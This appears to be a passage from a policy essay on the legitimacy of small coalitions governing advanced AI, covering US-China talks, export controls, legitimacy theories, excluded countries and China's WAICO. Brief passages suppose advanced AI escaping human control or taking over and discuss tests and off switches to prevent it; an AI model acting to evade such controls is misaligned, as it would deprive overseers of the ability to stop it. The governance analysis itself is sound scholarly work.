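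This seems to go further than the understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because Bessent did not say which military actions count as major, and a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves a hundred computer-selected targets in an hour. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, since a drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for permission.

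It is unclear from public reports whether the dialogue held its promised November round. The incident channel could still be a beginning. Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to come in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures. Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation suggests the later stages are a long way off.

### What would count as control

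An alliance controls advanced AI if someone other than the developer can stop a dangerous project in time, and if other countries can tell whether it has been stopped. None of the four plans has yet been tested in this way, and each would have trouble with a different part of the test.

Amodei's coalition would give good evidence that it can control advanced AI if a member government blocked a profitable model from one of its own leading companies because the model had failed a test for loss of control. Other members would need enough access to confirm the result, and the tests would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. The coalition would also have to use some of its lead to take precautions, because using all of it to build stronger systems sooner would put it further ahead without bringing those systems under control.

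O'Keefe's alliance relies on expulsion, which cuts a country off from chips and models. This could work against a small member but not against the United States, which controls most of both. The alliance would need some other way to make the American government enforce the common standards, such as a joint threat by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips. But those countries depend on the United States for defence, so they would find the threat hard to carry out.

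The AGI project would have to demonstrate its off switches and divided models in a realistic exercise in which American engineers tried to defeat them. It would also need to stop work if its members had doubts, even after they had invested enormous sums. MacAskill lists incompetence leading to an AI takeover among the risks of an international project, and shared ownership would not make an uncontrollable system safe.

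The treaty for a halt would offer the most direct control, because it would stop the dangerous work itself. Its inspectors would have to reliably find clusters of around 1,000 chips and distinguish forbidden training from the ordinary use of existing models. The hardest test would come if one of the two leading governments suspected the other of running a secret project and asked to inspect the building, a request the other could refuse under the current draft.

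## What would entitle a few states to act for everyone

Two governments might prevent a disaster by inspecting each other's data centres, but most of the world would have had no say in how they did it. Whether they have the right to make such decisions is a question of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules, and in the sociological sense if people accept that it has that right. Surveys can measure acceptance, but people sometimes accept a ruler who has no right to rule, so evidence of acceptance cannot settle the normative question. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways to answer it.

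### What governments have claimed

When governments mention humanity in their texts on AI, they can mean different things. They may claim only that everyone will benefit from what they do. They claim more if they say they are acting on everyone's behalf, because that implies some authority from the people concerned. Telling other countries that they must follow the group's rules is a third kind of claim. A company that invents a vaccine can truthfully say that the whole world will benefit, but the invention does not make it the world's doctor or give it the right to order anyone to take the vaccine.

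| Text | Everyone will benefit | We act on everyone's behalf | Others must follow our rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| G7 leaders' statement, 2023 | Yes | No | No, but members promote their approach abroad |
| Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | No | No | Not openly, but members help enforce one another's controls |
| US-China announcements, September 2026 | No | No | No |

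The Bletchley signatories made the first claim when they said they wanted safe AI "for the good of all". According to the UK government's published text, they also resolved to continue their cooperation and "broaden it with further countries", and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories gave no orders to other states. Their firmest language was about companies. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

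In their October 2023 statement on the Hiroshima process, as published by Japan's Cabinet Office, the leaders of the G7 (2023) promised to keep "humankind at the center" and said they expected their work to serve the common good worldwide, including in developing economies. They also told their ministers to consult governments and civil society in those economies, so they did not assume that they already knew what everyone wanted. G7 ministers later agreed to promote "our vision for advanced AI systems" at the UN and elsewhere, which is an attempt to persuade other countries rather than command them.

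Pax Silica's founders promised much less to the world. Their declaration, published with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), seeks prosperity and security "for our peoples". Its signatories agree to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Another version, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, specifies "countries or entities of concern". In a statement carried by LatestLY, the US State Department said the partnership was "not about isolating others". But whatever the purpose, a country that the members consider a concern will find it harder to buy their technology.

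The United States and China made none of the three claims when they announced their dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two presidents used grander language in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua, Xi said the international community had welcomed their new vision for relations between the two countries, and Trump said they needed to lead in promoting world peace, but neither explained how the rest of the world had expressed its approval.

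No government in these texts claims authority from humanity. The idea comes partly from observers such as Bitter, who wrote that the G7's "claim to universal legitimacy" was the one question left open at Évian, since China had no part in the discussions. But governments that claim little still face the question, because the authority a coalition needs depends on what it does to other people. An export ban affects outsiders in the same way whether the governments imposing it invoke humanity or only their own security.

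### A mandate

The simplest reason a group might be entitled to act for others is that those others asked it to. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, UN members "confer on the Security Council primary responsibility" for peace and security, and agree that the Council "acts on their behalf". They did this to ensure prompt and effective action, and people usually argue for small groups in AI on the same grounds.

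The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of which can veto its decisions. The other 178 UN members have promised to carry out those decisions, and in return they got some control over the Council. The Charter limits the Council's task, requires it to report to the General Assembly every year, and lets the Assembly elect the ten members without a veto.

The Security Council's mandate has defects. When smaller countries objected to the veto in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show what would happen if they insisted. Most of Africa and much of Asia were then under colonial rule, and the countries that later became independent could only accept the Charter as it stood or stay out. Amending the Charter requires the agreement of all five permanent members, so the other members cannot take the mandate back on their own. Even so,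 every UN member accepted the arrangement by joining, and can point to a text that defines what the Council may do.

The founders of the Antarctic Treaty had no mandate to act for everyone. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, declaring it "in the interest of all mankind" that Antarctica should be used only for peaceful purposes. India had asked the General Assembly to discuss the continent in 1956 and 1958 but dropped the request both times, and the twelve then negotiated among themselves. They promised to make appropriate efforts to ensure that nobody, including people from countries outside the treaty, acted against its principles.

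Few people now think the founders of the Antarctic Treaty usurped power, mainly because they restrained themselves. They were the countries with bases and expeditions in Antarctica, and seven of them claimed territory there. They gave up military manoeuvres and nuclear tests on the continent and let one another inspect any station at any time. Countries with no presence there lost very little and became somewhat safer.

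The treaty's leading members had protected a common interest in Antarctica without being asked. Their authority looked weaker in the 1980s, when they negotiated rules for mining there and so proposed to decide who could profit from the continent. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN that Antarctica belonged to the international community.

Ancient Roman law had a rule for unrequested help. Someone who repaired an absent neighbour's house could claim the costs if the work was useful, but had to account for it afterwards and could not act against the owner's express wishes. The rule made sense because the owner was away. A coalition that wants to look after the world's interests in AI has less excuse for acting without permission, because it can ask outsiders, nearly all of whom have had seats in the UN's Global Dialogue since July 2026.

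No AI coalition has a mandate like the Security Council's, but a much narrower one might be possible. The General Assembly could ask the governments with the best testing institutes to examine frontier models for specific dangers, warn every country about serious findings and report back each year. Those governments would gain a better claim to act for others without giving up control of their own laboratories. Kratsios's warning suggests that the United States would be reluctant to accept even this, because the General Assembly could attach conditions to the mandate.

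### A voice for the affected, or only for the bound

Many people think that anyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that this principle would give a say to far more people than its supporters usually intend.

The principle is circular because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who belongs to the group and which options they consider. Suppose a coalition is deciding whether to delay a model by a month. The affected people seem to be the company and its customers. If someone also proposes stopping chip exports, workers in Malaysian data centres would be affected too, and they might have proposed something else if they had been included. Goodin concluded that the principle should include everyone who might be affected by any option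 that could come up. For most important decisions, that would be nearly everyone in the world.

Goodin did not think it was practical to give a vote to everyone a decision affects, so he discussed substitutes. A group could limit itself to decisions that mainly affect its own members, or compensate the outsiders it harms. A coalition of AI-leading states that cannot give Peru a vote could still agree to pay for damage that one of its models does to Peruvian hospitals.

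A more basic objection is that being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband will greatly affect all four men, but the decision belongs to her. By the same reasoning, wanting to use a new American model does not entitle a Brazilian company to a vote on whether an American laboratory should build it. The comparison fails if the model could kill people in Brazil, because nobody has a private right to put strangers in danger.

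A rival principle gives a voice only to those subject to the rules, the people whom a government commands and can punish for disobedience. This is a much smaller group. If the United States limits training at its own laboratories, Americans are subject to the limit and can object through elections. A student in Nairobi who would have used the cancelled model is affected by the limit without being subject to it.

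Export controls are harder to classify. American rules apply directly to many foreign companies, including TSMC, which had to stop making advanced chips for Huawei. On the narrower principle, TSMC and its government have a good claim to a say. Huawei's position is less clear, because Washington kept it from buying the chips but did not order it to do anything.

Two political philosophers have debated a similar case, border control. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state coerces foreigners when it threatens force to keep them out, and therefore owes them a justification and a part in making the rules. David Miller replied in 2010 that blocking one option differs from coercion, which forces a person to do something in particular. Someone kept out of one country may still have plenty of other choices.

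Miller's distinction is less helpful to a coalition that controls the only source of something. A buyer refused by one of several chip makers can go to another, but if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly refuse to supply the machines for making advanced chips, the buyer has no comparable alternative for years. On either principle, outsiders have a stronger claim to be heard when the coalition leaves them no alternative.

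### Trusteeship

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti offers governments a less demanding standard. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he argued that the world used to resemble separate mansions but is now more like a crowded apartment building, where each household's choices affect the neighbours. Each state controls part of the world's resources and excludes everyone else from it. Because all people have equal moral worth, he argued, a state with this power owes something to foreigners as well as to its own citizens.

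Benvenisti argued that governments should consider how their decisions affect people abroad, listen to them, give reasons, and avoid any harm to them that can be prevented with little sacrifice. These duties apply to every state, whether or not anyone has asked it to act for humanity, and they do not require it to treat foreigners and citizens alike.

In the dispute over Britain's early access to new models, a government acting as a trustee could still have tested them first. But it would have asked how long hospitals in Kenya, as well as in Britain, could safely wait for warnings, and explained why it considered the delay necessary.

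The word "trustee" has a poor history in international politics. After the First World War, the League of Nations assigned former German and Ottoman territories to other powers as a "sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received South West Africa and had to report on it every year. When the League dissolved, South Africa refused to place the territory under the UN's new trusteeship system, and it extended apartheid there. Ethiopia and Liberia brought a case to the International Court of Justice, which dismissed it in 1966, ruling that they lacked a sufficient legal interest of their own. The General Assembly ended the mandate that year, but South Africa stayed until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

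A court can replace a private trustee who neglects a child's inheritance. The people of South West Africa had no such remedy, and neither do people who depend on American or Chinese decisions about AI. The duties Benvenisti describes are still worth having, because they give outsiders grounds for complaint and can improve decisions even when nobody enforces them. But having duties about how to use its power does not entitle a state to more of it.

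### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for many countries without a world electorate. They wanted a standard less demanding than universal democracy but stricter than trusting the goodwill of powerful states. They thought an institution could be legitimate without being fully just, as long as it did reasonably well on several criteria taken together.

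They first require the continuing consent of democratic states, but not of every state, because a dictator's signature is weak evidence of what the people want. The G7 has the consent of its own members, all of them democracies, and about 70 governments have endorsed the spirit of its AI process. But Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that a hundred states had joined none of the seven main AI initiatives, and some of those states are democracies. A council of the United States and China would meet this condition less well, because only one of its members is a democracy and all the other democracies would be outside it.

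An institution must also be minimally acceptable morally, meaning it must not persistently violate basic human rights. No existing AI coalition clearly fails this test. A treaty body could fail if governments used its registers of chips and researchers to persecute their opponents, or if it approved attacks on civilian data centres without good evidence.

Their next criterion is comparative benefit, which means that the institution provides something valuable that people could not get from a feasible alternative. A club can look good on this measure if the alternative is a deadlocked UN, but it still has to deliver something, such as the testing institutes' joint exercises. A declaration that doesn't change any laboratory's behaviour would not count.

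Buchanan and Keohane then look for integrity, meaning that an institution's conduct roughly matches its stated goals and procedures. The G7 promised inclusive governance in 2023, but in October 2026 it excluded non-member countries from its session on AI security. One closed meeting is not a serious breach, and there can be good reasons to discuss security in private. The breach would be serious if the G7 kept promising inclusion while making all its important decisions in closed meetings.

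Finally, outsiders need enough information to judge whether an institution meets the other criteria, and the institution has to be willing to revise its goals when critics show they are wrong. AI coalitions do worst on this criterion. The US, Japanese and Dutch governments never published their understanding on chipmaking equipment, and the White House has kept its framework for vetting models secret. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of ways to break into a power grid would help criminals. But a government can publish its vetting criteria, the number of models it has delayed and the general reasons for the delays without revealing how an attack works.

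Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for institutions that tell others what to do, so it suits the G7 better than it suits talks between Washington and Beijing. Two rivals who agree only to restrain themselves are not ruling anyone else, and the fact that one is a dictatorship would be a strange reason to forbid an agreement that makes them less dangerous. If they begin making rules for other countries, the lack of consent becomes a serious objection.

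### The argument from necessity

Defenders of small coalitions may answer that there isn't time to establish any of these grounds. Suppose only two governments can stop a project that is likely to kill people everywhere, and negotiations among all states would take five years. If the two governments wait for a mandate, the people whose consent they are seeking may die before giving it. Almost everyone would want them to act, including those who designed the voting rules.

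This argument is strong, particularly for dangers that a single developer could cause. People outside the coalition would be among the victims, so concern for their rights can't be a reason to let the disaster happen. International law already recognises something like this argument. In March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall and began leaking oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, British aircraft bombed it to burn the remaining oil. Britain had no authority over a Liberian ship there, but other governments did not protest.

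The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for such a defence in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of other states. A state also loses the defence if it contributed to the danger.

That last condition is awkward for the states that lead in AI. They host the laboratories, supply the electricity and often encourage the companies to go faster. If the danger comes from frontier AI in general, a host state can reduce it by stopping its own developers, so restraining foreigners is not its only option. A government has a weak case if it invokes an emergency against other countries while its own companies continue the same work.

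#### Who declares the emergency

Critics of the argument from necessity worry most about who decides that there is an emergency. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a state relying on necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for it are met. In practice, a powerful coalition usually makes that judgment first, and often nobody reviews it afterwards.

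AI's dangers are also much more disputed than those of an oil slick. In the weeks before the September 2026 summit, Trump dismissed fears about existential risk as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese state-backed media called an American executive's warnings fearmongering designed to help the United States. Both governments were treating claims of an emergency as a rival's tactic, but either might later make the same claim, sincerely or because it had become useful.

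A sincere government can also be wrong, a problem Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five governments can each act alone against a threat that does not exist, and each has a 10 per cent chance of believing it does. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one acts needlessly is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The more governments that can act alone, the more likely a mistake becomes, even if all of them mean well.

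Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If the threat is real and each government has a 10 per cent chance of missing it, the chance that at least one blocks a necessary response is again 41 per cent. Real governments share intelligence and have similar fears, so their mistakes are not independent. But the example shows why neither free action nor a universal veto is safe, and why it is useful to consult others before acting even when they have no veto.

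#### Who gains and when it ends

The government that declares an emergency may also benefit from it. Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, as Lawder and Chiacu reported. He may be right, but American laboratories would want him to say this even if the danger were small. When a government adopts a safety measure that puts it at a large disadvantage, outsiders have some evidence that its fear is genuine.

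Other states also reuse precedents. Some lawyers defended NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate". Chesterman points out that Russia later cited such arguments when it annexed Crimea and when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. If the United States may stop a foreign AI project on its own judgement, other countries will expect the same right.

Emergency powers also tend to last. When the main American law on export controls lapsed in August 2001, the president declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force, because they would otherwise have lost their legal basis. Presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Over those 17 years, it became an ordinary way of governing. The suspension of Fable 5 is a counterexample, since it lasted less than three weeks.

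#### Making emergencies accountable

The response to the Torrey Canyon suggests a way forward, because one country's improvised decision led to rules that other countries helped to write. Two years after the bombing, governments agreed a convention on when a coastal state may act against a foreign ship that threatens it with oil pollution. The state must normally consult the ship's home country first, but may skip this if the danger is extreme. Its response must be proportionate, and it owes compensation if it goes too far.

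Buchanan and Keohane made a comparable proposal for military force in 2004. A state that wanted to use force to prevent a future attack would present its evidence beforehand, and an impartial commission would investigate afterwards. If the evidence proved false, the state would face a penalty. A similar duty would make leaders think harder before they acted against a foreign data centre. This duty would be hard to impose on the United States or China, but either could accept it voluntarily to show that it was sincere about the danger.

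Necessity can justify a quick, limited act against a specific danger. It is a much weaker justification for a permanent council, because the council's members would have had years to ask everyone else.

### Restraining oneself and restraining others

A coalition can slow its own laboratories or deny technology to other countries. Governments often describe both as AI safety, but denying technology to others needs considerably more authority.

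Part of the reason is that a government that restrains its own companies uses authority it already has. American law applies to American companies, and American voters can remove the people who wrote it. Chinese citizens have far less control over their government, but that does not give outsiders a say in Chinese domestic law. A company in Vietnam has no say in either government. When the US government decides what that company may buy from a willing seller in Taiwan, it decides for two parties that never authorised it to do so.

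A government that limits its own laboratories gives up money and perhaps military strength, so it is unlikely to do so without a reason. But limiting a rival's laboratories gives it a relative advantage even when the safety argument is poor. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is limiting a rival for safety or for advantage, so they can reasonably ask for published evidence and a chance to reply.

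Mistakes in domestic and foreign restrictions also harm different people. If the United States stops a harmless model at home, Americans bear much of the loss and can press for a change. If it wrongly denies chips to a university in Jordan, American officials don't have to answer to the people who bear the loss.

A single state has a good defence for refusing to export its own goods, such as Nvidia's chips in the American case, because nobody is obliged to sell and keeping goods at home takes nothing from anyone. This defence is weaker when the state also forbids foreign companies to sell theirs, and weaker still when every supplier joins in and the buyer has no alternative. Sabotage or bombing, which some proposals would allow against countries that never signed a treaty, would need the strongest justification.

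Another objection is that self-restraint also affects outsiders. If the two leading countries halted frontier AI, patients elsewhere might wait longer for new medicines. That is a real loss, and by Goodin's principle those patients should have a voice. But outsiders do not normally have a right to have someone else build a risky product for them. They have a much stronger claim not to be exposed to its dangers without their consent. A government that lets its laboratories take serious risks is already imposing those risks on the rest of the world, and needs to justify that at least as much as a halt.

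Some measures fall between the two. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells AI in its market, so they limit foreign developers, but a developer can avoid them by not selling there. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went to an American company, but it effectively denied foreign users access.

### Two decisions from one week in November

Washington gave an example of each kind in the same week. On Monday 16 November 2026, according to Lawder and Chiacu, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. On Thursday, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions.

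The Shenzhen understanding restrains the armed forces of the two states that made it. Their leaders already had authority over those forces and needed no mandate from anyone else. People in other countries had no voice in it, but it takes nothing from them and may make some of them less likely to die because of a machine's mistake. Chesterman notes that governments more capable of using autonomous weapons have generally been less willing to accept even voluntary limits on them. If the two leading AI powers keep their promise, that reluctance makes it more valuable.

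The public knows of the understanding mainly from Bessent's television interview, and Xinhua did not mention it in its report on the meeting. The two governments have the right to make this promise, but outsiders cannot tell exactly what they promised. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the governments should at least publish the same text.

The chip restrictions need more justification. They apply to Chinese buyers and to data centres in other countries, whose owners may have to turn away customers who are breaking no local law. American legislation authorises the restrictions, but the people they restrict had no say in it. The 2018 export control act exempts such rules from the usual American requirement to publish a draft and invite comments, so foreigners may not get the hearing Benvenisti would want for them.

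The case for the restrictions therefore depends largely on whether they are necessary. If Chinese developers are close to building something that could cause a catastrophe and would not stop when asked, denying them computing power might be justified without their consent. But Bessent himself said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, which suggests the administration was managing a competition more than responding to an imminent disaster.

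Washington could give other countries a better reason to accept its restrictions on advanced chips by holding American companies to the same conditions. It might, for instance, require any developer seeking a large number of them to pass a published test for loss of control, and apply that test to OpenAI and Anthropic first. Chinese companies would probably still object to being graded by an American agency, but they could no longer say that only foreigners had to prove they were safe.

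## What excluded countries lose and how they respond

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the secretary-general, found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives. People who object to small coalitions often cite this figure.

The seven were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. A country counted only if it had itself endorsed the text. Belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough. The experts left out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

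The choice of initiatives affects the result. No outside country could have joined the G7 ministers' statement, so only G7 members could have belonged to all seven initiatives. The tally also counts Tuvalu and Pakistan equally, regardless of population. India, China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil had each joined at least one initiative, so the 118 countries that had joined none make up 61 per cent of the UN's members but have less than a third of the world's people, though that is still more than two billion.

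The number of excluded countries has fallen since 2024, mainly because governments have created new forums that are easy to join. The largest change came from the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven, 2024 | Of those, signed up to WAICO by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 10 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 13 |
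| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 28 |

If WAICO counts as an eighth initiative, the number of countries outside all of them falls from 118 to 90. Counting the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 would lower it further. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, and only 75 belonged to any of the original seven initiatives, so at least about 15 of the 118 must have endorsed it. Also counting the UN's Global Dialogue, where every member has a seat, would bring the number to zero. But none of these additions gave any government new influence over what a laboratory in California or Hangzhou builds.

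### What a closer look at participation found

Okolo and Raji studied participation across one convention, three sets of principles and several high-level meetings, but did not try to produce a total. They use the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation.

No Global Majority country had signed the Council of Europe's convention by July 2025, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate it. For those five, at least, the reason was not that they had been excluded. In the study, nine Global Majority countries are OECD members or adhere to its AI principles, and all but Egypt are Latin American. UNESCO's recommendation reached far more countries, and Latin American governments later based their Santiago Declaration on it.

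The third set of principles, the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, came from civil society groups and policy experts. Okolo and Raji list all three sets under standards bodies, although none is a technical standard that engineers use to measure a model's safety. Their study therefore reveals little about who sits on the committees that write such standards. The UN's experts counted 117 AI standards from the main technical bodies by mid-2024 and found no agreed definition of words as basic as "fairness" and "safety".

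Okolo and Raji's main finding is a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in the best-known forums. They argue that countries should help start the work, because being invited to sign a finished agreement is not real inclusion. They also describe meetings that Global Majority countries led, including a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. More than 2,000 delegates attended, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed its declaration.

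The study is qualitative. It records who attended and who signed, but it cannot show whether a delegation changed the text. Leadership also does not determine what an agreement will contain. India hosted the New Delhi summit in 2026, and the declaration paid more attention to development and did not address severe risk.

### What being outside costs

Governments have not yet agreed on how dangerous a model may be before its developer must stop, but excluded countries risk having no vote when that threshold is set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a few regulators let a company release a model that is good at finding software flaws after their own hospitals have had 60 days to make repairs. Hospitals in a poorer country that need 180 days would be exposed for 120 days after the release. An official from that country, if included in the decision, would have asked for a longer delay or for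 help with the repairs.

Excluded countries also adopt standards written by others, and these may not suit them. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy identifies four kinds of risk, including environmental harm, such as electronic waste and the threat data centres pose to water supplies, and risk to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by the risk their uses pose, from minimal to unacceptable, and a government that copied it would miss much of what worries the African Union.

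Borrowing rules can still be better than starting from nothing. A Nigerian bill that Okolo and Raji discuss requires developers to assess risks but does not divide them into levels. The EU's risk categories would have filled that gap.

Access to chips and models is uncertain for any country that does not control them. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks, but a power company that builds its defences around a model needs to know it will still have the model next year. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks such changes in American policy may make China look like the more predictable partner.

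A country outside a coalition also has a weaker claim to the coalition's benefits, and the members can reduce or withdraw whatever they give it. A UN press release quoted by IISD, a Canadian research institute, made the broader complaint that AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say".

Joining a coalition would not immediately change much for the poorest countries. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to 2024 figures cited by Okolo and Raji. That may be why many governments ask for help with skills and infrastructure before they ask about dangerous models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while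 most other groups put safety first.

#### Kenya

Kenya is one of the best-connected African countries in AI diplomacy. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, and it was the only African government among the first members of the network of testing institutes. France invited it to the G7 summit at Évian, and it is a founding member of WAICO.

These seats have had some practical value. The network's second joint exercise tested models in Kiswahili, which might not have happened without a Kenyan member. But when G7 digital ministers met in October 2026, Kenya attended the session on protecting young people and not the one on AI security. It also cannot require any developer to hand over an unreleased model.

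Kenyans have also helped to make AI safer without gaining much from it. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. They took home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, the contractor Sama, $12.50 an hour.

The AI summits and the G7's Hiroshima process did not cause those wages, because the work took place before either began. A seat at the Bletchley summit would not have raised the workers' pay either. Kenyan labour law might have, as might a government able to bargain with OpenAI over the terms of its hiring in Kenya. Kenya has had plenty of invitations but has few means of compelling foreign companies to act.

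### When outsiders gain anyway

Defenders of small coalitions can answer that outsiders become safer without making any sacrifice themselves. In the earlier example of 20 states, each of the four coalition members gained 2 while each outsider gained 12. If the United States keeps a dangerous model off the market, people in Paraguay are safer, and their government has given up nothing.

People everywhere are better protected when a coalition removes a danger at its source, as when a company repairs a model before release or never trains it. But some kinds of protection have to reach each country separately. When a software maker publishes a repair, for instance, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so anyone who installs it late may be in more danger than before. A bank with early access to a flaw-finding model can fix its systems in advance, while a bank in Lagos without that access may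 see the repair on the same day as the attackers.

The defenders' argument fails when members protect themselves by withholding something from everyone else. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, denied a hospital in Osaka a tool for finding flaws in its own network, which did not make the hospital safer. Strict rules can also leave outsiders worse off by pushing risky work into their territory, where officials may be unable to supervise it.

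Even when a safeguard does protect people, countries may disagree about whether it is worth the delay. Holding back a model that reads chest X-rays would cause little harm in Munich, which has plenty of radiologists, but might lead to deaths in Malawi, which has very few. Malawi's government might still prefer to wait, but it would want to weigh the risk for itself and have some assurance that the coalition would not drop the safeguard as soon as a member found it expensive.

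### Whether citizens accept agreements among a few

Public acceptance is separate from benefit, and some of the clearest evidence on it comes from climate policy. In 2013 the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve published an experiment in which about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States compared pairs of imaginary climate agreements. Each agreement's features varied at random, including its cost, its penalties and whether 20, 80 or 160 countries took part, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

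People were more willing to support climate agreements that included more countries. They also preferred lower costs and a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. The effects were similar in all four countries, although people in some of them supported climate action more in general.

A government that joins a small AI coalition might therefore have more trouble winning support at home than one that joins a large one. But the result is weak evidence of sympathy for outsiders. Larger climate agreements spread the burden across more countries, and respondents may simply have disliked free riders. They also all lived in rich countries that would probably belong to any club, so their answers cannot show how people in Pakistan would regard an agreement made without their country.

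Surveys on AI have asked broader questions. One published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About three-quarters of respondents saw a need for international laws on AI. Both a UN treaty and a pact between Washington and Beijing would be international, so this result doesn't show which of them the public would accept.

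### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Excluded governments can respond by joining a different organisation, such as WAICO, which President Xi Jinping announced at a conference in Shanghai. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said there that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A seat gives a country power only if the country can use it to change what stronger members would otherwise decide.

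Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the ministry counted 38 founding members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan, but no G7 members.

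*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members and cites a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half of the world's people. Their combined share is about 40 per cent according to UN population figures, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

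#### What the charter gives members

When Guey and colleagues mapped AI bodies in June, WAICO had almost no formal machinery. The July agreement supplied much of it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes its main provisions:

- Any state can apply to join. The charter sets no criteria, and the members approve applications.
- A Council of all members takes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council elects its own chair.
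- Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. They try to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.
- Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies, individuals and other donors can also contribute if the Council agrees.
- The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it.

On paper, these rules are generous to small states. With 38 members, 26 make a quorum, and if only 26 attend, 18 votes are enough to pass a decision. The other members could outvote China because it has no veto, whereas each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution on peace and security.

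At first, one or two members could make decisions for the whole organisation. China ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and was the first country to do so. If only two others ratify it, two members will make a quorum. Magliveras writes that one favourable vote could then carry a decision, though only if the other member present abstained. He warns that WAICO would in effect become a bilateral arrangement.

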